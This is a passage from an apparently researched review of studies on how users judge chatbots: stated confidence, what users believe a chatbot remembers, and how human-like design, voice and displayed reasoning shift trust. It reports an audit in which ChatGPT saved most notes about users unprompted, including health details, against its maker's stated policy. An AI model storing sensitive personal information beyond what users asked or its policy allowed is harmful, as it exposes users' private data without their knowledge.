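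The 179 participants were more confident when the model expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of quality.

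They also tested whether wording that matched the model's confidence would help. The researchers had assigned each answer "sure" or "not sure" wording regardless of how confident the model was, so for this test they kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these responses, people's calibration and AUC were both closer to the model's.

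This is promising, but nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who used one might learn to rely on the wording more, or might stop noticing it after a week. Better judgments also didn't lead to better answers, since participants who doubted the model rarely knew the right answer, though outside an experiment they could have looked it up.

The wording would need testing too. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that chatbots use "likely" for a chance of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. Someone who reads "this is likely" would therefore underestimate how confident the chatbot was. Whether they also underestimate its accuracy depends on how often the chatbot is right when it says "likely".

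Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why explanations sound more confident than they should. One is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. If the first hypothesis is right, developers face an awkward choice, because the explanations users like best are also the ones that mislead them.

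### Generalising from one answer to another

People also see an AI do one thing well and form expectations about what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. A participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets on subjects ranging from law to logic puzzles. The researchers didn't name a model, so participants couldn't go by a product's reputation. They also didn't present the model in a particular role, such as a companion, which Chen and colleagues found can change beliefs.

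For most random pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. Mistakes tended to affect their estimates more than successes did. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these changes, and it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. An AI that makes one silly mistake early on might therefore lose more of a user's confidence than it should.

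Their examples show how reasonable inferences can fail. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly answered a question about income and saving, and participants became more confident that it could do a piece of arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on. We would expect a person who knew that to be able to say which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who stabbed a man or one who took away a child's games for skipping school, but the model gave the wrong answer.

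A more capable model can give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic. They assume the second can do all of mathematics, so they also give it single-variable problems, and more of the answers they get are wrong.

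To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight models on how well people's expectations would match the models' answers. The score depends on how sure a user must be before using an AI's answer. If she must be at least 99% sure, confidence in a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as doubt about a right one. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for users who need to be only 50% sure, but the worst (0.379) for users who need to be 99% sure. The much smaller Alpaca 7B had the best score for these users (0.392).

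This is weaker evidence against large models than it sounds. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and roughly equals people's average doubt about those questions. People would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. Failing fewer questions does not improve GPT-4's score. The beliefs in this calculation were also the small language model's predictions for 500 sampled pairs of questions, not participants' answers. The more worrying result is that the predicted confidence in failed questions was above 60% for all eight models.

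*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) extends the theory by treating an AI as reliable in some areas and unreliable in others, without users knowing which are which. A high average can therefore be a poor guide to how well the AI will answer the next question. Vafa and colleagues suggest that interfaces could help by showing people where a model does well.

But people don't always act on their beliefs. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

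### Newer models

The models in these experiments are long out of date. If people's confidence had stayed the same while accuracy rose, they would now overestimate the models less, and on some tasks they would underestimate them. The ECE of 0.29 for GPT-3.5 is therefore a poor guide to how people judge a chatbot in late 2026.

Users can ask a chatbot how sure it is, so recent tests that compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy are still useful. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model how likely it was to resolve each of 87 mathematical conjectures and then had it try. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between those two percentages, so the model was overconfident across nearly the whole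 range. It still tended to give higher estimates to the conjectures it resolved. A mathematician could therefore have used its estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many it would resolve.

On a different task, some models were underconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) had models name the author of a text and say how confident they were. Anthropic's Claude models were right more often than their stated confidence implied, so a user who took their figures literally would have underestimated them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with about 5% for the DeepSeek model.

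Several other tests found that models were overconfident. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found this for all eight models on a set of questions that combine text and images. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest expected calibration error on that set, at 0.108, while one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by almost 60 percentage points. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly every answer a confidence between 90 and 100. In one condition, 123 such answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, and 83% of them were right. That is a fairly small calibration error, but a user can't tell from the confidence scores which 17% were wrong.

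*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models using the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models didn't always improve on older ones. Two models beat the human tester, but the study included only one person. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A developer therefore can't correct a model's confidence by subtracting a fixed amount, and users can't judge how far to trust it on every task from one calibration figure.

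A model could also decline to answer when it doesn't know, but Yona and colleagues explain why most models guess instead. In published studies, the AUC for a model's confidence on factual questions is usually between 0.70 and 0.85, so any rule that blocks wrong answers also blocks many right ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with an AUC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. Developers are often unwilling to accept that loss, so getting an answer from a chatbot is weak evidence that it knows. Yona and colleagues propose that the model answer but express its uncertainty honestly, which is close to what Steyvers and colleagues simulated.

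People may overestimate how well they do with an AI and still trust it too little on some questions. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which 246 people used AI to solve 20 problems from the US law school admission test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. People who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, the AI working alone scored higher than the people using it, partly because they sometimes overrode its correct advice.

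### What users think a chatbot remembers

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users about stored memory, taking ChatGPT's as the main example. "RAG", short for retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for the look-up step in such a feature. The researchers identified four ways in which users thought about memory:

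| Belief about memory | An example from the interviews | When the belief is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts for one chat | Memory exists within a dialogue "but not across dialogues" | The product has no stored memory, or the user has turned it off |
| It becomes training data | The company relabels old chats and puts them into the model | The company trains on users' chats, though this is separate from the memory feature |
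| The system processes and selects information | It picks out points to remember and keeps them in a separate place | The product saves notes about the user |
| No clear idea | "I don't know how it works" | There is no definite belief to check |

Zhang, Ma and colleagues call the first belief a misconception, but it is a fair description of many chatbots. Participants also used several products, including the Chinese chatbot Kimi and older versions of ChatGPT, so a belief may be true of some and false of others. One participant described the system as stacking the earlier text of a dialogue onto each new question, which is roughly how a context window works. The participant was right about memory within a chat, even if the interviewers were asking about something else.

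Technical knowledge didn't guarantee a clear understanding of the system. One participant worked in AI research but had never used the memory feature. Another mentioned neural networks and large numbers of parameters, then admitted to being unclear about the details.

Beliefs about memory affected what people did. Some who thought memory ends with the chat started a new chat to get rid of a bad instruction. That works if nothing carries over between chats, but a saved note could bring the instruction back. One participant who thought chats become training data worried that the company had been using personal information for training from the beginning.

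In earlier interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked 19 ChatGPT users to draw and explain how they thought it worked, including what happened to the text they typed. Eight thought the company used their input to judge the quality of the answers, for example by noting whether the user seemed satisfied. Ten thought their input became training data. The other participant's view was unclear.

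Models can memorise parts of their training text and reproduce them for someone else. Participants who thought of their input only as a measure of quality struggled to imagine how a later model could repeat it. Only three participants raised this risk before the interviewers did. One had seen it happen when a coding assistant completed a classmate's name with the classmate's school ID.

Two participants thought ChatGPT was training a personal model for each user. One had noticed that its answers got much better during a conversation. The answers may well have improved, because the context window contains more relevant information as a conversation goes on, but that isn't evidence that the model has changed. The other participant didn't want to share an account in case someone else's messages spoiled the training.

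Fourteen of the 19 participants didn't know that they could stop OpenAI from training on their chats. When the researchers checked in August 2023, the easy-to-find setting also turned off chat history. Users could opt out and keep their history by filling in a separate form, but no participant found it. OpenAI therefore caused some of the confusion, and a clearer setting might have helped more than a lesson on how language models work.

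Both sets of interviews were too small to estimate how common these beliefs are, though 18 or 19 people are enough to discover that a belief exists and to write better survey questions. Zhang, Ma and colleagues' participants were also between 19 and 27, and most were students or had technical backgrounds. The earlier interviews took place before ChatGPT had its current memory feature.

Other research on users' expectations mostly covers what they want. Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing Emotional Support*, gave 22 lonely people a tool for building their own supportive chatbots and followed them for at least a week. Participants asked for adjustable memory settings and ways to manage past conversations. In Zhang, Ma and colleagues' interviews, one person wanted a chatbot to remember what they had confided, and another said that it would then feel like someone who knows you.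 Users may therefore take good recall as a sign of closeness, but the fact that they want a chatbot to remember something doesn't show that they believe it will.

### What ChatGPT had saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 users in Europe, the US and elsewhere. The users donated copies of their ChatGPT data, which people can request under European data protection law (the GDPR). The researchers searched the files for uses of ChatGPT's note-saving tool and traced each note to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 notes belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

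Only 4% of the notes followed a detected request to remember something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without one, which OpenAI's documentation allows when information may be useful later. The true share of requests may be somewhat higher, because the software looked for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", and the listed examples are all in English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Still, the software would have had to miss a great many requests to change the conclusion that ChatGPT created most of the notes without being asked.

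About 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names. About 7% contained data in the law's more sensitive categories, most often about health, and 35% of participants had health information saved. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. These percentages are rough because the language model GPT-4o labelled the notes, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample.

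GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the notes, and its labels for this content agreed much more closely with people's. Most of it concerned what users wanted, but some was more intimate. One note recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the notes as directly grounded in what users had written. That figure seems to be the average share of a note's words that also appeared in the user's messages or earlier notes, so it is weak evidence of whether a note was true. A better measure is GPT-4o's judgment of whether each note followed from the conversation. GPT-4o rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the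 last group probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said, such as a note that a user likes Nirvana when they had only asked for similar bands.

### Errors in both directions

The audit gives some idea of how each belief from the interviews could be wrong. A user who thinks that memory ends with the chat may not realize that the system is saving notes about her health or her fears. Most people in the audit could have made this mistake, since 65 of the 80 had at least one saved note and very few notes were saved at the user's request.

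A user who expects ChatGPT to remember everything would also be wrong. Fifteen people had no saved notes. Even in conversations that produced at least one note, only about 9% of users' messages led to one. The other messages may still be in the company's logs, but that doesn't help a user who expects the chatbot to bring them up. The audit didn't test whether ChatGPT used its saved notes when they were relevant.

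Complaints are a poor guide to how often recall fails. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used software to sort Reddit discussions of seven chatbots by the problems people reported, and found that performance failures were the most common. But many people who have to repeat themselves won't post about it, and someone who never learns that a chatbot's menu didn't account for her allergy has nothing to report.

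Reducing one of these errors can make the other worse. If ChatGPT followed OpenAI's policy perfectly, it wouldn't save a nut allergy that a user mentioned in passing, because that is health information. This would protect a user who assumed ChatGPT wouldn't remember the chat, but endanger one who assumed it would account for the allergy when planning next month's menu. In practice, ChatGPT saved some health information and presumably left out much more, so neither user could have known whether it had saved the allergy without checking the saved notes.

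Nobody can calculate a signed gap from this evidence, because the interviews covered only users' beliefs and the audit covered only saved notes. They also covered different groups. The later interviews were with young Chinese users, while the audited users were mostly American and European, and nearly three quarters of them were men. Researchers could measure the gap by questioning people before they donate their data. Each person would list ten facts that they had told ChatGPT, some trivial and some sensitive. For each fact, they would estimate the chance that ChatGPT had saved it and the chance that ChatGPT would use it when relevant. Researchers would then check the first estimate against the donated file and the second with a few test conversations from the same account.

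## Experiments that change a system's design or presentation

Comparing users' estimates with their saved notes would show how wrong the estimates were. Finding out why they were wrong takes an experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of a system, such as one with a voice and one without.

If the versions perform equally well, an experiment like this can measure a change in overestimation without a yardstick. In the signed gap, g = b − s, the observed success rate s is then the same for both versions, so it cancels out:

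g₁ − g₂ = (b₁ − s) − (b₂ − s) = b₁ − b₂

Suppose one group thinks a chatbot with a voice has a 70% chance of remembering an allergy, and another group thinks the same chatbot without a voice has a 60% chance. The voice raised the gap by 10 percentage points, whatever the true rate is. It made people overestimate the chatbot if the true rate is 60%, but underestimate it less if the true rate is 90%. Most researchers use rating scales instead of probabilities, so their results show the direction of a change in belief more clearly than its size.

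### A more human-like chatbot

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. In its first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim a body or emotions. Participants then rated it on ten five-point scales. The share who gave it a 4 or 5 was 68% for being humanlike, 75% for being conscious, 78% for being empathetic and 90% for being intelligent.

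The researchers also asked participants what, if anything, made the chatbot seem human or not human. They mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), its grasp of their perspective (24.4%) and the speed of its replies (22.5%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people judge human-likeness by how a chatbot converses, and seldom by whether it seems sentient. That is plausible, but the contrast between 75% and 0.5% is less striking than it looks, because people explaining why a chatbot seemed human will name something they noticed, and nobody can directly observe consciousness in a chatbot. The 75% is also hard to interpret because participants could have chosen "conscious" to mean that the chatbot was alert to what they typed. In Colombatto and colleagues' US survey from the same summer, the median answer about ChatGPT's conscious experiences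 was only 6 out of 100.

The 24.4% figure comes closer to measuring the belief that a chatbot "understands me", but it includes people who complained that the chatbot had missed their point. It is also approximate. A language model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and when two researchers sorted a sample by hand, their agreement was weak (average kappa 0.28).

Ratings varied a lot between countries. The average "humanlike" rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Ratings rose with age until about 50 and then fell. Men and women gave similar ratings, and so did heavy and light users of AI.

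The second study tested whether design could change these impressions. It had 2,400 participants, 400 from each of six countries, and four versions of the chatbot, which combined two settings:

| Setting | Less human-like | More human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Design characteristics | Robot emoji, fast and even replies, neutral tone | Human emoji, a name such as Alex, replies of varying speed and length, informal tone |
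| Conversational sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, asks follow-up questions, adapts to the user's style |

"Humanlike" ratings were 0.386 points higher with both settings on "more human-like" than with both on "less". Changing only the design characteristics raised them by 0.204, and changing only the sociability raised them by 0.181. These add up to almost exactly the combined effect, so the effect of each change doesn't seem to have depended on the other. The combined effect was a little over half the difference between the two groups of countries in the first study, though some of that difference may reflect how people in different countries use rating scales.

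Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not detectably change. The intelligence and competence ratings should not have changed, because every version ran on the same model. But 90% of people in the first study had already rated the chatbot as intelligent, so that rating had little room to rise.

To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers had participants play a game for money. Each participant received 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. Someone who sent 60 and got 90 back would finish with 40 + 90 = 130 points. Participants knew that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, so sending a lot suggests that they expected it to share anyway. The game therefore tests whether people expect the chatbot to treat them well more than whether they believe its factual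 claims.

People sent almost exactly as much to the most human-like version as to the least (d = 0.002, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Further tests ruled out a difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, which is good evidence of little or no effect. Self-reported trust didn't rise overall either. People did send more messages to the most human-like version (d = 0.25), perhaps partly because the chatbot also wrote more.

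The results for individual countries are less certain. In Brazil, human-like versions increased self-reported trust, and more people saw the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like design but a factual manner reduced both. But each version had only about 100 participants per country, so the study could detect only fairly large effects within a country. With six outcomes, six countries and three comparisons, the researchers made 108 estimates, and about five would pass the usual test of significance by chance alone. They call these analyses exploratory. An upload problem also kept them from formally registering their study plan. The country results are a good reason to test a product in more than one country, but they are weak evidence about how Brazilians or Japanese people in general respond.

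Schimmelpfennig and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to medical advice or emotional crises. A conversation about food gives people little reason to wonder whether the chatbot cares about them.

### Machine, tool or companion

Chen and colleagues varied what people heard about language models without changing the models. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were under five minutes long and shared a narrator, an introduction and a conclusion. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought language models have each of 40 capacities.

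| Rating (1 to 7) | After the companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

"Emotional" is the researchers' informal label for a group of capacities that participants rated similarly, which is why it includes having intentions. The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by 0.53 points each, but the emotional ratings were still near the bottom of the scale. The video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, and the effect persisted when the researchers left those five out, so participants weren't simply repeating what they had heard. Some may still have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

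The machine and tool videos didn't detectably lower the ratings compared with no video, so the results give no evidence that a short explanation corrects overattribution. But people who had watched any video were more confident in their ratings (4.95 against 4.47). An explainer could therefore make users more confident in their beliefs without changing those beliefs.

People who watched the tool video trusted what language models write more than people who watched the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31), even though the companion group credited the models with the most mental capacities. The tool video also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39, against 4.70 with no video).

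A second study with 604 people in August 2025 tested whether the videos also affected how much people relied on a model's answers. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of the answers were right, and half contradicted themselves. One of the contradictory answers said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that Jamaica has banned all diving there, and then that tour companies run trips.

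The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities. Reliance hardly differed between the groups:

| Video | Share of answers that agreed with Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The machine video did make people warier of contradictions. Participants overall agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its inconsistent ones, while those who had seen the machine video agreed with 87% and 57%. This caution couldn't improve their accuracy, because the researchers had made inconsistent answers correct as often as consistent ones. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a better sign of a mistake. Participants got about 45% of these two-choice questions right, slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because many of the true answers are surprising.

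In an appendix, Chen and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about language models predicted their reliance. People who credited the models with more cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often, but crediting them with more emotional capacities had no detectable relationship with agreement. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which people who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent were more likely to take its advice.

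The size of this relationship helps explain why the videos had no detectable effect on reliance. The coefficient was 0.163, so each extra point on the cognitive scale multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.18, which would raise agreement from the average of 75.5% to about 78.4%. The companion video had raised cognitive ratings by only about half a point in the first study. Even if the relationship were entirely causal, we would expect the video to raise agreement by about 1.6 percentage points. The companion group agreed about 1.5 points more than the average of the other three, but each group's figure has a margin of error of around five points, so the study can't distinguish a small effect from none.

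The belief may also not be the cause. About half the participants rated language models after working with Theta, so a good or bad experience could have affected their ratings. Among people who saw the companion video, those who had already used Theta gave cognitive ratings of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't. Using an unreliable system seems to have reduced the video's effect.

Cognitive ratings were also lower in August 2025 than in November 2024 (5.22 against 5.58 on the capacities both studies included). Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. But they also switched from recruiting people who said they knew little about AI to recruiting people who rarely used it, so the two samples may have differed from the start.

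### Voice and the word "I"

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 US adults asked a mock chatbot 20 fixed questions. Everyone got the same answers, except that some began with "Here's what I found" and others with "Here's what the system found". Half the versions also read the answers aloud in a synthetic voice.

The voice raised human-likeness scores by about 0.7 points on a scale from 5 to 25 and led people to rate the answers as more accurate. The answers were identical, so at least one group must have misjudged their accuracy. But the voice had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, or on whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere.

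The word "I" had no detectable effect on human-likeness. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. Developers therefore have little reason to expect that removing "I" would correct users' beliefs. The experiment changed only one opening phrase, though, so a chatbot that says "I worry about you" may have a different effect.

Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, report the same pattern for 1,530 US adults. Giving the system a voice made people see it as more human-like and more accurate, but having it say "I" had no general effect. People aged 18 to 26 saw the system as less human-like and trusted it less than older people did, but there was no sign that the voice affected the generations differently.

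### What a chatbot writes about itself

Researchers know less about which wording makes a chatbot seem conscious, a question the review *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes as sparsely studied. The review's main direct evidence comes from *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, on eight features, such as fluency and empathy. Then 123 South Korean adults rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage, and the researchers analysed each person's ratings separately.

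Two features stood out for raising perceived consciousness. Self-reflection, in which the AI described itself as a distinct entity and examined its own internal states, had a clear effect on 39 people, and expressing its own emotions had a clear effect on 35. Displays of knowledge usually lowered perceived consciousness, with a clear effect on 39 people. Even the strongest features clearly affected only about a third of participants each. The researchers grouped participants by what influenced them and found seven groups, including one that responded mainly to unexpected ideas and another that found fluent passages less conscious.

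Kang and colleagues didn't randomly add or remove features, so passages about the AI's feelings may also have differed from others in topic or style. A better test would have a model rewrite the same reply with and without the self-reflection. Still, the result may help explain why consciousness ratings didn't change in the six-country experiment. Those chatbots could be warm, but the researchers' rules against deception seem to have kept them from claiming human emotions.

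People who knew more about language models, or used them more, thought it more likely that Claude was conscious (correlations of 0.34 and 0.31). Teaching people about the technology may therefore not reduce this belief, though the correlations may also arise because people who already found AI impressive read about it and use it more.

### References to earlier chats

A chatbot can store a conversation without mentioning it again. In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023) tested the effect of mentioning it. They had 169 people talk to a chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing. One version quoted what the user had said the week before, another paraphrased it, and the third referred to the earlier conversation only in general terms.

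People rated chatbots as more intelligent and more engaged in the discussion when the chatbots quoted or paraphrased them, but they were no keener to continue using those chatbots. The paraphrasing was simpler than it may have seemed. Software matched each user's answer to a category, such as preventing gum disease, and the chatbot later inserted a sentence the researchers had written for that category. This is more advanced than ELIZA's "EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR", but it works on a similar principle.

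People whose chatbot quoted them were more worried about it collecting too much personal information than people whose chatbot spoke only in general terms. The researchers had told everyone that they would store the responses, and the quoting didn't increase how much they collected. A chatbot that keeps everything but rarely mentions it could therefore leave its users less concerned about privacy than if it repeated their words to them. Concern was low in all three groups, but the conversations were about flossing, which isn't a very sensitive subject.

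*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that presented itself as remembering the user with one that presented itself as forgetting. Some participants liked the first chatbot's continuity, while others were uneasy that it kept their answers, especially on emotional topics. One participant who used the forgetful chatbot ruled out a relationship with it because "it doesn't even remember what you said previously". This suggests that a product that exaggerates its memory might also make some users feel closer to it.

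Neither experiment asked people to predict what the chatbot would recall. A developer could easily add that question to test whether users who see a chatbot mention their sister once then expect it to remember her allergy too.

### Visible reasoning

Many chatbots now display "thinking" before they answer. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested how this affects people's impressions. They had 234 US adults describe two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about a difficult feeling. Before answering, the chatbot displayed a statement for five seconds. Some participants saw one about aiming to be supportive and empathetic, and others saw one about relying on expert knowledge. A third group saw no statement.

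The researchers generated the advice with the same prompt in every condition, so the statement was a display that had no role in producing the advice. It still changed the ratings, which were on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Rating | No thinking shown | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
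| Perceived empathy overall | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 |

Compared with no thinking, the supportive statement clearly raised ratings of emotional responsiveness and overall empathy, and the expert statement clearly raised ratings of understanding and trust. Competence ratings didn't differ detectably. This is one of the clearest cases of presentation making people feel better understood by a system, though the scale combines understanding with trust.

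The wait may have contributed, because only the groups that saw a statement waited an extra five seconds. One participant felt supported because the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully". Adding a group that waited five seconds without seeing any text would separate the effect of the wait from that of the statement. Other participants found the supportive statement fake or patronising, and some were disappointed when ordinary advice followed it.

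Showing an AI's reasoning can also change people's decisions. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information about personality fit that they knew the AI lacked. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference here, although longer explanations raised people's confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

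People may not read the reasoning closely enough to judge it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, introduced omissions, contradictions and made-up details into an AI's reasoning about moral situations and showed it to 800 people. Participants tended to trust the AI when they agreed with its conclusion, whether or not the reasoning was flawed. A confident tone made them examine the reasoning less closely but left their stated trust largely unchanged.

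### A human name

The evidence on names is much weaker. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots with the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named "Sam". Participants wrote more to Sam and rated it more capable of acting and feeling, but not significantly more trustworthy. They found D12 slightly friendlier.

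Most participants suspected that both Sam and D12 were chatbots, so a cue can apparently affect people who don't believe it. But Sam differed from D12 in the claim to be human as well as in having a human name, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues changed the name along with several other features, so neither experiment can isolate the effect of a name.

### When human-likeness, capacity and trust separate

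In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what makes a chatbot seem human-like from what makes people trust it. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to be minimally, moderately or very warm, with the same three levels for competence. Each of 58 people, mostly students, tried all nine combinations. Warmth strongly affected how human-like the chatbot seemed and slightly affected trust. Competence strongly affected trust but had no detectable effect on how human-like the chatbot seemed. Trying every version probably made the differences more obvious to participants than they would be to someone who uses only one chatbot.

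Another 57 people used versions of the chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy: writing as if it shared the user's feelings, and showing that it had worked out what the user was feeling. Both made the chatbot seem more human, but only the second raised trust.

The table summarises the experiments, along with Kang and colleagues' study of existing passages.

| Feature | What moved, and by how much | What did not detectably move | Sample |
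|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like design and sociability (Schimmelpfennig and colleagues) | "Humanlike" +0.386 on a 5-point scale; messages sent, d = 0.25 | Intelligence, competence, consciousness, trust | 2,400 |
| Companion video (Chen and colleagues) | Cognitive and emotional capacities, +0.53 each on a 7-point scale | Agreement with answers (second study) | 470 and 604 |
| Voice (Cohn and colleagues, 2024) | Human-likeness, about +0.7 on a scale from 5 to 25; perceived accuracy also rose | Overall trustworthiness, intention to check | 2,165 |
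| "I" instead of "the system" (same experiment) | Perceived accuracy, up for medication and down for careers | Human-likeness, overall trustworthiness | 2,165 |
| Self-reflection and emotion in the text (Kang and colleagues) | Perceived consciousness, for 39 and 35 people respectively | No clear effect on most people | 123 |
| Paraphrasing earlier chats (Cox and colleagues, 2023) | Perceived intelligence rose (p = 0.009) | Wish to continue | 169 |
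| Visible thinking (Cox and colleagues, 2026) | Empathy +9.8 (supportive), understanding and trust +9.9 (expert), out of 100 | Competence | 234 |
| Human name and introduction (Dolan) | Agency and experience rose | Trust | 22 |
| Warmth, minimal to maximal (Kadambi and colleagues) | Human-likeness +1.31, trust +0.60 on 7-point scales | None of the ratings discussed here | 58 |
| Competence, minimal to maximal (Kadambi and colleagues) | Trust +2.31 on a 7-point scale | Human-likeness | 58 |

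These results seem to conflict with the common finding that people who see an AI as more human-like also trust it more. Cohn and colleagues (2024) found that correlation in the same experiment where the voice made the system seem more human-like but not more trustworthy overall. The correlation could arise because some people give high ratings to everything, or because a good answer makes a system seem both more human and more trustworthy. In either case, making a system more human-like wouldn't necessarily make people trust it more.

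The same problem affects Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*. They gave 1,256 people different versions of a financial adviser chatbot and concluded that anthropomorphism makes its advice seem less risky by increasing trust. But their analysis used how human-like each person found the chatbot, not which version they received, so random assignment doesn't protect this result from other differences between people. Finding the chatbot more human-like was associated with seeing less risk among people who knew little about finance, but more risk among those who knew a lot. So if a human-like adviser does mislead people, novices are probably in more danger.

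A human-likeness score is therefore a poor substitute for measuring overestimation. If a developer removes a chatbot's name, emojis and warm tone, users may rate it as less human-like but still believe just as many of its wrong answers. Describing a chatbot as a tool produced more trust than describing it as a companion, so a developer who switches to the tool description could increase overreliance on the chatbot's answers, even if fewer users think it has feelings.

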